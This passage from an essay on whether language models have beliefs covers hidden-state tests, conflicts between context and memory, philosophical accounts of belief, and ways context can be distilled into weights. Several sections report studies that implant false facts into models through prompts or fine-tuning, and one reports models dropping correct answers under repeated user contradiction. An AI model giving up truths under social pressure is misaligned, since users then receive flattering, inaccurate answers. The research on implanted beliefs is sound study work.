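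The imitation had some practical value. With four notes, Llama 3 8B was right about 65% of the time when predicting which of two biographies people would remember better, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Thinking of a number

All these tests leave the material in the context or, with the four notes, put a written summary there. Huang and colleagues instead asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. The prompt included a ready-made reply in which the model said it had done so. They then asked, in 200 separate runs for each number, whether that was the number. If $p_i$ is the share of runs in which the model says yes to $i$, a truthful player who has chosen a number should give

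$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i=1.$$

Seven models never said yes. The total was 0.205 for o3-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, both of which write out reasoning. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the correct total of 1, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and almost zero when it was 1 to 40. Even a total of 1 wouldn't prove much, since a model could reach it by saying yes at random one time in ten.

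Two further tests are less convincing. In one, GPT-4o had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When each question named the object, so that there was nothing to keep in mind, it still contradicted itself in 158, so most of the failures must have a cause other than poor working memory.

The other test was a number trick. The model had to think of four numbers, then copy, move and discard them over several turns until two equal numbers were left. Without written reasoning, no model succeeded more than 26% of the time. With written reasoning, o3-mini reached 97% and DeepSeek-R1 100%, but o4-mini only 36%. DeepSeek-R1 could have succeeded without keeping its numbers from the first turn, because the replies in between were ready-made and it could have picked four numbers at the end and worked through the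 whole trick then. GPT-4.1 mostly failed to finish because it took the numbers to be missing. Huang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but saying that the numbers are missing is a fair description of the transcript.

### Playing hangman with hidden reasoning

A model with hidden reasoning could write the secret word there when it hosts a game of Hangman. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless failed as hosts. According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning after each turn, so the secret word is lost.

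They tested this more carefully with two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model for its secret word. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, testing five words that fitted the game so far, including the one the model had revealed. The model passed if it confirmed only the revealed word. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

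| What the model could read, besides the conversation | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, updated every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover the four models. Four existing memory systems that retrieve notes from past conversation did little better at hangman than no memory system, because they stored what the players had said but not what the model had decided. Private records worked, when they did, because they stored the secret as text. The table therefore shows a workaround for being unable to hold unstated content, and gives no evidence that the models can hold it.

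Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model can't reliably answer guesses about a secret word from the public conversation alone. Suppose the conversation fits both "jazz" and "card", and the player guesses "z". The right answer is yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "card". But a model that reads only the conversation has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities of yes and no.

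The proof allows one exception, a model that always chooses "jazz" in response to that conversation. It could answer every question correctly because it could work out its secret again each time. But it can't silently make a choice that the text doesn't determine. The key-value cache doesn't change this, since the program can rebuild it from the text. Chance normally enters only when the program draws a token, which then becomes part of the text.

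### Conclusions that nobody writes down

Most of these tests have little to do with belief. Asking a model to find the letter two places back, or the latest value in a list, tests whether it can use its context. It could do both tasks without taking anything to be true. The secret number isn't a belief either, since a model can choose "seven" without judging that anything is true. But the same reasoning applies to conclusions.

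Suppose a model reads a detective story and, partway through, its activations come to represent the butler as guilty, although it writes nothing about him. Unlike the secret word, this conclusion depends on the text. It also leaves traces in the cache that the model can use when processing later tokens, so an unwritten thought can persist after the model moves on to the next token.

Even so, the model may not keep its conclusion that the butler is guilty. The clues are also in the cache, so the model may use them again when generating a later token and favour the gardener, especially if the user's question hints at him. People often keep a conclusion long after they have forgotten the evidence for it, which is part of what makes it a standing belief. If the model only reaches the same verdict again each time someone asks, it has something closer to a disposition to believe. Researchers can't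 tell which it has from the answers alone, just as they can't tell whether a model that always answers "seven" chose the number at the start or works it out each time. They could find out by altering the cached activations that represent the butler's guilt, leaving the clues unchanged, and seeing whether later answers change.

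## What attitude a model takes to a claim in its context

A user tells a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and asks how to get there from Florence. The model tells her to take a train to Roma Termini and continue by metro. Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Space Needle in Paris, but here the weights are unchanged, and in a new session the same model would say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It isn't obvious what attitude the model has to the claim about Rome while it writes the directions.

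### Five descriptions of the same directions

A model told by a user that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may make a passing judgment that goes against its standing belief. Its weights would still favour Paris, and it would take the tower to be in Rome only for a moment, as a tired person may agree that it is Tuesday while knowing that it is Wednesday. Or the model may form a new belief that lasts for one session, based on the user's word, just as people learn where most foreign landmarks are from other people.

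The model might instead be supposing that the tower is in Rome, as if the user had asked it to imagine this. Or it may be reporting what is true according to the text, as someone who has read the stories can say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. The ratings of a story's mood that Bigelow and colleagues call beliefs are reports of this kind, because they are about a text.

The remaining candidate is acceptance. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that attitudes other than belief also guide practical reasoning. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. Suppose a hiker thinks a walk will probably take four days but packs food on the assumption that it will take five. She would still bet on four, but she isn't pretending, because she really will carry the extra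 food. Bratman distinguishes acceptance from both supposition and pretence.

*Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* adds that acceptance rests on belief, although the two are distinct. The hiker accepts the figure of five days because she believes that running out of food would be worse than carrying too much. So a model that merely accepts that the tower is in Rome would seem to need some belief as a reason for accepting it, perhaps that the user wants directions that fit her premise.

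### Observations that would tell them apart

The directions fit all five descriptions, but the descriptions differ in what the model should do next.

| Attitude to "Rome" | The user pastes in an encyclopedia entry that gives Paris | The user asks for a three-day itinerary in Paris | The user says the directions are finished and asks where the tower is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing judgment against a standing belief | Returns to Paris easily | Includes the tower | Answers Paris |
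| Belief for one session | Returns to Paris if the entry outweighs the user's word | Leaves the tower out | Answers Rome |
| Supposition | Keeps to Rome within the exercise | Leaves the tower out only if the itinerary is part of the exercise | Answers Paris |
| Acceptance for a task | Keeps to Rome while the task calls for it | Leaves the tower out only if the itinerary serves the same task | Answers Paris |
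| Reporting the text's view | Reports that the texts disagree | Includes the tower | Answers Paris |

The last column removes the framing without giving the model any new evidence. Deleting the sentence about Rome would be easier, but the model would then have no trace of the claim and would answer Paris whichever description of its attitude was right. A retraction ("I made that up") is not much better, because it removes the evidence of a model that believed the claim and also ends the exercise for a model that was only supposing it.

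The best way to distinguish supposition from acceptance is to see how a model acts when its actions have real consequences. A model that accepts the claim would buy the user a ticket to Rome if it had a booking tool, whereas a model that only supposes it should check with her first. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures a model's stated beliefs separately from its tool calls, and the two could easily be inconsistent in this case.

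All of these tests are imperfect because the model may misread what the user wants. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. This makes it difficult to tell whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs or led it to play a role.

### Competition between recalled and supplied answers

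Whatever its attitude to the claim, the model has two answers available, Paris from its weights and Rome from the prompt. In 2023, Yu and colleagues studied such conflicts using prompts about capital cities. They found some attention heads that promoted the memorised answer and others that promoted the one in the prompt.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced the conflict between supplied and recalled answers through the layers of GPT-2, using 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The supplied answer ("Google" in this example) beat the recalled one ("Apple") in 96% of them. Early layers build up support for "Apple" at the word "iPhone", and attention then carries information about both answers to the end of the prompt. The supplied answer takes the lead after the fifth of twelve layers. The attention heads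 that help the recalled answer mainly lower the score of "Google" rather than raise that of "Apple". But "Redefine" is close to asking the model to suppose the claim, so these prompts provide little evidence about whether GPT-2 would believe an ordinary assertion.

The division of labour between heads is less clear in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia but found that heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Other researchers have looked for directions in activation space instead. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a direction in a single layer that can be used to adjust how much a model relies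 on its context.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, asked whether models use such directions when nobody is steering them. They kept a false claim the same and changed how authoritative it sounded. Qwen2.5 7B followed claims like "The grass is definitely purple" 90% of the time, but only 14% when the prompt presented them as unverified rumours. They then swapped the part of the activations associated with authority between matched prompts, at eight layers. This closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions closed almost none of it.

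A source's authority should matter to someone who believes a claim, but it need not matter to someone who merely supposes it. However, a model that only reports what the text asserts would also be sensitive to authority, because a text that passes on a rumour that grass is purple does not assert that grass is purple. The word "definitely" also seems unlikely to persuade anyone who already knows that grass is green.

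*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) provides stronger evidence that this attitude is not belief. When the prompt contained a single claim, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time, whether their stored knowledge of the fact was shaky or firm. A believer would give up a firm opinion less readily than a shaky one, while supposing or reporting a claim need not depend on earlier opinions.

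### Use, challenge and withdrawal

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put false facts into Llama 3.3 70B in several ways, including by prompt, and tested how deeply the model held them. One of the 24 facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test it indirectly, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. With a persuasive system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), the model generally used the false facts even in indirect tasks, except for facts as absurd as gravity following an inverse cube law.

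This wide use suggests that the model is neither making a passing judgment nor merely reporting the text's view. But the model gave up the prompted facts when Slocum and colleagues told it to answer from what it actually believed, or had a second model argue against those facts over four turns. A model would give up a supposition under these conditions, but it might also give up a session-long belief that rested on one prompt. The instruction to scrutinise its beliefs also included a statement that the model had learned something false, which would give anyone who believed it a reason to change their mind.

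Role-play is a clearer case of a model saying something without believing it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an "aether". Prompting a model with a persona changed what it said but had little effect on the readings of truth probes. Even after fine-tuning on a persona's answers, Llama 3.3 70B stood by the persona's false beliefs only 14% of the time when a user asked "Are you sure?", compared with 65% for truths the persona would have accepted. It often gave up the false claim while staying in character.

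The attitude can also differ between models that give the same answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings. They then contradicted the model for up to four turns, stopping if it explicitly adopted a particular wrong answer. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 95.8% of cases and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 92.5%. When they asked the question again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model was right every time and Llama only 8% of the time. The two models answered different sets of questions, because each had to know the answers first. The DeepSeek model's adoption of the wrong answer looks like a passing judgment, or mere politeness.

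Llama's behaviour is harder to classify. In a controlled follow-up on 46 of its errors, Dutta and colleagues asked it to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any earlier claims. It was right 16 times with the whole conversation in its context, and 42 times with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment. This looks like a session-long belief that disappears when its source is removed, but when they removed all the pressure and kept Llama's original correct answer, it was right only 23 times. Perhaps it took the instruction too literally, since the only claim left to disregard was its own.

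Many of the replies also fit none of the five descriptions. In an earlier run with five models and 126 such errors, the models with the full history gave the right answer 68 times, repeated the false one 20 times, and abstained or hedged 36 times.

Even after a successful correction, the original claim can still influence a model's predictions. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found that in eight of nine models a corrected value still shifted later predictions towards it. People show a similar effect with grammar. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted", they are slightly more likely to give the next verb an object, although that reading turned out to be wrong. Nobody would say that these readers still believe the man hunted the deer. So if the user corrects herself and "Rome" remains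 a little more probable than it was before her original claim, that is only weak evidence that the model still believes the claim.

For a well-known fact like the tower's location, supposition or acceptance seems to fit these results better than a session-long belief. Models use a supplied claim widely, follow it almost regardless of how well they know the truth, and mostly drop it when someone challenges them. None of these studies made errors more consequential, which might have distinguished supposition from acceptance.

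### In-between believers

The conflict between Paris in the weights and Rome in the answer resembles the case of Juliet in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008). Juliet is a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues for racial equality with complete sincerity, but she often acts otherwise. On the first day of term black students never look bright to her, and an excellent essay from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student.

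Schwitzgebel's verdict on Juliet depends on the account of belief in his *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). On this account, someone believes there is beer in the fridge if they match, well enough, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. These include going to the fridge when they want a beer, feeling surprise if there isn't any, and inferring that there is beer in the house. Some failures to match the cluster can be excused, as when a stingy man believes there is beer but doesn't offer a guest any. Juliet's reactions are too varied to excuse in this way. She matches only part of the cluster for believing in equality, so Schwitzgebel calls her belief "in-between".

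Other philosophers give a definite answer. Zimmerman holds that Juliet believes in equality, and Hunter that she doesn't. Gendler agrees with Zimmerman but attributes Juliet's biased reactions to a more primitive, habitual state called "alief". Schwitzgebel objects that habit and reasoning are too entangled for us to assign belief to only one of them.

His advice about describing such cases applies well to the model. He has a computer that is mostly stable but tends to crash after a print job, and he thinks it is more accurate to say when it crashes than to call it stable or unstable. Likewise, one can say that the model answers "Paris" unless a sentence like the user's comes first, without saying more.

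The comparison with Juliet is weaker. She has a settled pattern of conduct, and her judgment and reactions can conflict at the same moment. She may know this and work for years to change it. The model's two answers come from different inputs. All its dispositions might favour Rome while the sentence is in its context and Paris when it isn't, so it would not be divided at either time. Rowbottom proposes that Juliet switches back and forth between two beliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that this leaves her belief unspecified while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. That is a good objection for Juliet, but a model has an obvious neutral condition, a prompt without the sentence, so switching describes the model better than it describes her.

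Schwitzgebel has another case that is closer to a belief lasting one session. At a party he meets a man called Jerry, whose name he will forget within a minute, and he asks whether he believes, as they shake hands, that the man's name is Jerry. If someone asked him in the lobby, he would give the right name if it were still as prominent in his mind as it is now, but not if his mind had moved on. He thinks there may be no fact about which condition to hold constant, and that the choice depends on why one is asking. For the model, the corresponding choice is whether to hold the context constant. A user in the middle of the conversation has reason to do so, while a developer deciding whether to release the model does not.

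A model could still be an in-between believer within a single session. Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed, realises he must take another route, and drives to the bridge anyway the next morning. The model would be like Ben if it said "Rome" when asked where the tower is but included the tower in an itinerary for Paris. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the usual pattern, at least for plausible claims.

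Ben might say afterwards that he knew the bridge was closed. Schwitzgebel suggests that knowledge may be more like a capacity and belief more like a tendency, so Ben can know this without quite believing it. By that standard, a model may still know that the tower is in Paris while it directs the user to Rome, as long as it can answer correctly when she asks another way.

### Same answer, different evidence

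Even a full description of what a model says now would leave out how firmly it holds the claim. *Same Answer, Different Future* measures this with coins. Its nine models have between 8 and 397 billion parameters, and the study sets their predictions in six ways. (It uses the two methods that alter activations only on some of the smaller models.)

| Method | What the researchers do | How many tosses the prediction should be worth |
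|---|---|---|
| Shown | List the tosses in order | The number of tosses |
| Summarised | Give only the numbers of heads and tails | The number of tosses |
| Told | Quote a source's estimate and its past accuracy | Depends on the source |
| Instructed | Tell the model to assume a certain probability | No limit |
| Steered | Add a direction to the activations for a shown list | The length of that list |
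| Transplanted | Copy the final activations from a list of 64 tosses into a list of 8 | 64 |

The researchers then show the model $m$ further tosses, usually 16, and see how far its prediction moves. If $\pi$ is the share of heads that the original information conveyed and $\kappa$ the share among the new tosses, they fit

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

Here $a$ measures how much the old information still counts and $S$ how much the new tosses count. Their ratio gives the weight $w$, the number of new tosses that the old prediction is worth. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and has seen $n$ tosses would have

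$$a=\frac{n}{n+m+2},\qquad S=\frac{m}{n+m+2},$$

so that $w=n$. After 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ would be 0.78 and $S$ about 0.20. If a model instead gave both a value of 0.4, its 64 tosses would be worth only 16.

The most direct test, which needs no formula, paired a list of 64 tosses with a summary of 64 tosses, using cases where the model's estimates differed by at most 0.02, and added the same 16 new tosses to each. An ideal observer would change its estimate equally in both cases. Of the six models the researchers could run themselves, four changed their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as much after the summary as after the list, and one changed its estimate 2.5 times as much after the list. Only Qwen3 32B treated the two alike, and it stopped doing so when the question changed. Across all nine models, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when given as a list and as 9 to 151 when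 given as a summary.

Predictions produced by steering were the most fragile. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, a single change to the activations produced the same prediction as a real list of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with more than 40% for real lists. A neutral passage about a library, as long as the new tosses, left the steered prediction in place, so the evidence in the tosses had removed it. In Qwen3.8 27B, which has a different architecture, steered predictions lasted about as well as those from real lists.

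If models recover the strength of their evidence by re-reading the text, having the counts in the text should help. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the counts, and 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. Their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

Two of the methods come close to the attitudes that might explain the directions to Rome. Someone instructed to assume a probability should ignore new tosses, while someone who believes a probability because a source stated it should eventually revise it in response to them. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, no model revised a probability it had been instructed to assume, and five of the six locally run models revised one that a source had stated. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, kept to the source's probability as if it were a rule. But when asked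 only about the next toss, Llama revised the source's probability too, and four models revised the one they had been instructed to assume. An ideal observer would base both answers on the same opinion, but a model can treat the same probability like an assumption when answering one question and like a belief when answering the other.

Suppose one user says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and another tells the model to assume so whatever else it reads. The model might write identical directions for both, and the directions alone would not show whether it believed the claim, assumed it, or did neither. An encyclopedia entry placing the tower in Paris might change the model's answer to the first user but not the second, though the result could also depend on whether they ask which city the tower is in or which station is nearest. The model also learned the tower's location in training, which it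 could not have done for an unfamiliar coin. If it stops saying Rome after reading the entry, it may have weighed the new evidence, or it may have gone back to what it would have said anyway.

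## How beliefs enter the weights and how they are revised

When the boy at the zoo accepts his mother's answer, the judgment takes a second or two, but the next day he still believes that kangaroos are marsupials. Judgments usually produce standing beliefs like this. When a user tells a model something new and the model accepts it, however, the weights don't change, and the text and cache normally disappear when the session ends.

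### What happens during sleep

Consolidation turns recent experience into lasting memory. On the usual account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, keeps temporary traces of experience. The brain replays these traces, especially during sleep, and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually builds them into its own networks. *InfiniteICL* (Cao, Cai and Lam, 2025) describes this as a restructuring in which connections between neurons form and disappear, and memories strengthen or fade.

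In his interview with Patel, Karpathy compares a person's waking day to a context window that the brain distils into its weights overnight. He says language models have no such distillation phase, and it isn't obvious which part of a model would correspond to the hippocampus.

On the way home, though, before he has slept, the boy already believes what his mother told him, and the memory still depends on the temporary store. So the context can serve as a temporary store for as long as the session lasts, but the model lacks the transfer to the weights.

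### The comparison with amnesia

A model without this transfer resembles a person with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a conversation but forms few lasting memories of new facts or events. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, developed the condition in 1953 after a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. He could still talk about his childhood, but he didn't recognise researchers he had met many times.

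The comparison with Molaison describes the start of a new session well, but it overstates how much a model retains between sessions. Molaison got better with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he never remembered practising. His brain was still making some lasting changes, whereas ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights.

Molaison also had a past he remembered. People forget where they learned most of what they know, but they remember some occasions, such as a particular lesson or a day at the zoo. A model can generate the sentence "Kangaroos are marsupials" but can seldom identify which document it learned this from.

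A model can hold a claim it was trained on without showing any sign of remembering the training. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that asserted a false claim, then asked the models which false claim they had recently been trained to believe. Some named the right one, but models named the same claim about as often when asked which *true* claim they had recently been trained on. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the training had made the subject salient, so that it came up readily whatever the question. When they mixed in ordinary web text and started each training document with a special marker, the effect almost entirely disappeared, while the models held the claim about as deeply as before.

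### If you can't revise it

The amnesia comparison takes for granted that the model has old beliefs and merely fails to add to them. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, gives a reason to doubt this. The argument has two premises:

1. If someone believes a claim and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, rationality requires them to revise the belief.
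2. Rationality requires a revision only if they can make it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.

So anyone who believes a claim despite evidence against it can revise the belief. Helton requires only the ability, so a stubborn person who ignores the evidence can still have the belief. The revision must be something the person does, but it needn't be voluntary, just as people fall asleep or recognise a friend's voice without deciding to.

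The words "already have" matter because someone who can't read Mandarin has no obligation to correct a mistake by looking at a Mandarin text, even if they could take a course and learn. But a person's other attitudes don't excuse them. A juror who dislikes the defendant too much to see that he is innocent should still change their mind, because dislike is a mental state and not a missing skill.

The hard case for Helton is Sheryl, who learns from good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffers a small brain lesion that leaves her unable to give up this one view but otherwise doesn't affect her mind. She sees flyers for the market's move to Sundays, and even comes across it on a Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton's argument implies that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays, and that her view must be something else, such as an assumption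 or a pretence.

Most people would presumably say that Sheryl believes it, since she says so sincerely, acts on it and reasons from it. Helton replies that these signs aren't enough, even together. Carolyn, a teenager in a novel, sincerely maintains that her uncle is a vampire and acts accordingly, but the fantasy helps her cope with knowing that he abuses her. This reply seems weak in Sheryl's case. We hesitate to say that Carolyn believes the fantasy because she has an underlying contrary belief, which Sheryl lacks.

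Still, the argument is worth taking seriously for models, because their weights stay fixed whatever the evidence. Helton also rejects from the start any theory on which people have few or no beliefs, but we can't assume from the start that such a theory is wrong about models.

### Judgments without standing beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to Helton that a model may have only occurrent beliefs. As support, they point to models that learn from the prompt and answer better after a few examples. A model asked for Marie Curie's nationality, for instance, often does better if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They also cite research in which GPT-2 learned from examples much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would.

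It is normal to judge that something is true without having believed it before. Someone who hears a crash in the kitchen may judge that a plate has just broken, but that judgment relies on standing beliefs about what breaking plates sound like. A model's judgments rely on its weights, which on this proposal hold no beliefs.

In Helton's example, Sheryl infers that the market is on the day after Thursday. Helton thinks it is unclear whether Sheryl believes this conclusion or merely supposes it, because it rests on a view that isn't a belief. If Helton is right, it is equally unclear whether a model believes what it infers from its weights, and most of its judgments depend on its weights.

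A better answer is that fixed weights are not much like Sheryl's lesion. A flyer doesn't change what Sheryl says, but a model that reads it will usually say, for the rest of the session, that the market is on Sundays. (The model may be repeating the flyer without believing it, but that is a separate problem.) Because the context is part of the session's standing base, new text can change more than the model's momentary judgments. Goldstein and Levinstein may therefore have conceded more than they needed to.

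### Whose revision?

The developer can change the weights by retraining the model, and one might offer this as another reply to Helton. But retraining is more like a surgeon repairing Sheryl's lesion than like Sheryl changing her mind, because the developer chooses the data and runs the training, and the model can't start the process in response to a good objection. Retraining is also a bit like the Mandarin course, which would give the student an ability they don't yet have.

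A model doesn't control its training, but that alone shouldn't disqualify training as a way of forming beliefs, since people don't control memory consolidation during sleep either. The more serious problem is that training may not respond to evidence in the right way. Slocum and colleagues varied whether the people and institutions in their training documents were well known, fictional or missing. This didn't affect how far the models adopted the false claim, but repeating the claim more clearly and making the documents more consistent with each other did. A reader who ignored who was speaking would judge evidence poorly, but might still have beliefs.

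An agent that trained itself on its own notes every night would be a harder case. If the training software were a permanent part of the agent and ran in response to what it had learned that day, there would be much less reason to deny that the agent had revised its own beliefs.

Helton counts weakening or suspending a state as revising it and sets no minimum duration, so a change that lasts only one session could count as revision. Goldstein and Levinstein add that people also forget what they have learned. But someone who forgets a correction doesn't usually return to the old mistake with full confidence, whereas a model does in its next session.

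Whether this matters depends on what is supposed to have the belief. In response to a different worry, that models behave too inconsistently to have goals, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent. Such an agent could revise its view of the market and never return to the old one, because it wouldn't exist in the next session. But if the belief is supposed to belong to the model that a company sells to millions of people, no conversation can change what that model will say about the market in later sessions, so by Helton's standard it has no belief about the market.

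### Training a text into the weights

Engineers can supply a version of the missing transfer. In context distillation, they train new weights to answer without a text as the old weights answered with it. If $\theta$ is the old weights, $\theta'$ the new ones and $c$ the text, the aim is that

$$P_{\theta'}(r\mid q)=P_{\theta}(r\mid c,q)$$

for every question $q$ and response $r$. Suppose that a model with a memo in its context says with probability 0.9 that the budget meeting is on Thursday. After successful distillation, it should say so with the same probability when there is no memo. Training works by reducing a measure of the mismatch, such as

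$$\sum_r P_{\theta}(r\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{P_{\theta}(r\mid c,q)}{P_{\theta'}(r\mid q)},$$

which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree.

Cao and colleagues moved 90% of each text into the weights of Llama 3 8B and left the last tenth in the context. The model first wrote 200 questions that a user might ask about a text, with answers based on it, and 200 freer continuations. The researchers then trained the model on the 200 items whose probability depended most on having the text. Compared with a model that had the full text, the trained model did 84% as well at recalling facts, 98% as well at a task that it had to learn from 300 examples, and 117% as well on questions about facts that the text had changed.

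Some of this success came from the text that was still in the context. With only the last tenth of the text in context and no training, the model scored 31.4 on the test of factual recall, compared with 53.6 for the full method. Even so, the training clearly put a good deal of the text into the weights.

Cao and colleagues liken the procedure to consolidation, and the self-written questions do look something like replay. But the equation copies everything about how the old model answers, including its attitude to the text, so distillation can make a response permanent without turning a supposition into a belief. If the old model said "According to your memo, it's on Thursday", a perfect copy would also cite the memo, even with no memo in its context. If the old model was only supposing that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the new model would behave in every session as if someone had just asked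 it to suppose this.

### Context as a change of weights

There is also a mathematical sense in which context changes the weights without any training. Let $W$ be a feed-forward block's first matrix. For some token, let $a$ be the vector that $W$ multiplies when the model doesn't have the context, and $a_C$ the vector when it does. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that removing the context and adding

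$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

to $W$ gives exactly the same output for that token, as long as $a$ isn't zero. It is the smallest change that makes $(W+\Delta W)a$ equal to $Wa_C$.

A toy case with two-number vectors shows how it works. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the context, the multiplication gives $Wa=(3,4)$. With it, the result is $Wa_C=(4,2)$. The formula gives

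$$\Delta W=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\-0.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying the new matrix $W+\Delta W$ by the old vector $a$ gives $(4,2)$ as well.

This has the same form as the edit that made a model give Paris as the Space Needle's location. The two formulas are identical if one drops the matrix $C$ from Meng and colleagues' formula and takes $a$ as the key and $Wa_C$ as the value, though their edit changes the feed-forward block's second matrix and this one changes its first.

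The simple version of the theorem leaves out the step that adds a block's input back to its output. With that step, the context also corresponds to a change in the block's biases. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version in a ten-layer transformer and found that replacing the context with the corresponding weight and bias changes gave the same outputs to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the design of Google's Gemma models, if certain intermediate values also aren't zero. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also extends the result but leaves models trained on language to future work.

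None of this abolishes the line between weights and context, because any change in what goes into a multiplication can be redescribed as a change in the multiplier. A customer who buys eight apples at \$3 each pays the same as one who buys four at \$6, but the shop hasn't raised its prices, and the next customer still pays \$3 an apple. Dherin and colleagues are clear that the computer never makes the weight change they describe, which is only equivalent to what the computer does.

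The change also differs for every token. Suppose another token has the vector $(2,1)$ and the context makes no difference to it. That token needs no change to $W$, but the matrix above would shift its output by $(0.8,-1.6)$. In general, no single change to $W$ can exactly reproduce the context's effect on every token. A standing belief, by contrast, is supposed to be one lasting state that can be used to answer many questions.

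A single fixed change to the weights may be able to approximate the exact changes. For a one-layer transformer trained to fit linear relationships, Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for up to 100 sample inputs and found the single change that came closest to all of them. On new inputs, the model with this "thought patch" and no context did nearly as well as the original with the context. Such a patch could be saved and would outlast the session, so it is a much better candidate for a standing state than the exact changes are. These experiments do not show that it would work for a language model reading a memo.

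### Learning from a prompt and learning from training

If context and weight changes were interchangeable in practice, a model should draw the same conclusions from a fact however it learned it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave the model the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning, then had it choose between possible answers.

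The difference was clearest on the invented celebrities used to demonstrate the reversal curse. With all the facts in its context, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero because it always picked names that had been prediction targets in training.

Lampinen and colleagues also built a dataset from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the words with nonsense so that the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. If the facts say that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, the model should infer that gruds are rony. Putting the facts in the context again worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin, both on this kind of inference and on reversals. For the largest sets of facts, the researchers could put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because longer contexts caused interference. Both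 methods gave poor results when the only fact provided about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

Fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals in this connected world, but not with the isolated celebrities. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may be able to infer in another way that eagles are birds. So how well a model can use a fact from training seems to depend partly on what else it learns with that fact.

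Dherin and colleagues' result suggests one reason for the difference. A fact in the context is equivalent to a different weight change for each token of each question, while fine-tuning makes a single change before any question is asked. That isn't the whole explanation, since a single lasting change can support reversed questions if the training data is right.

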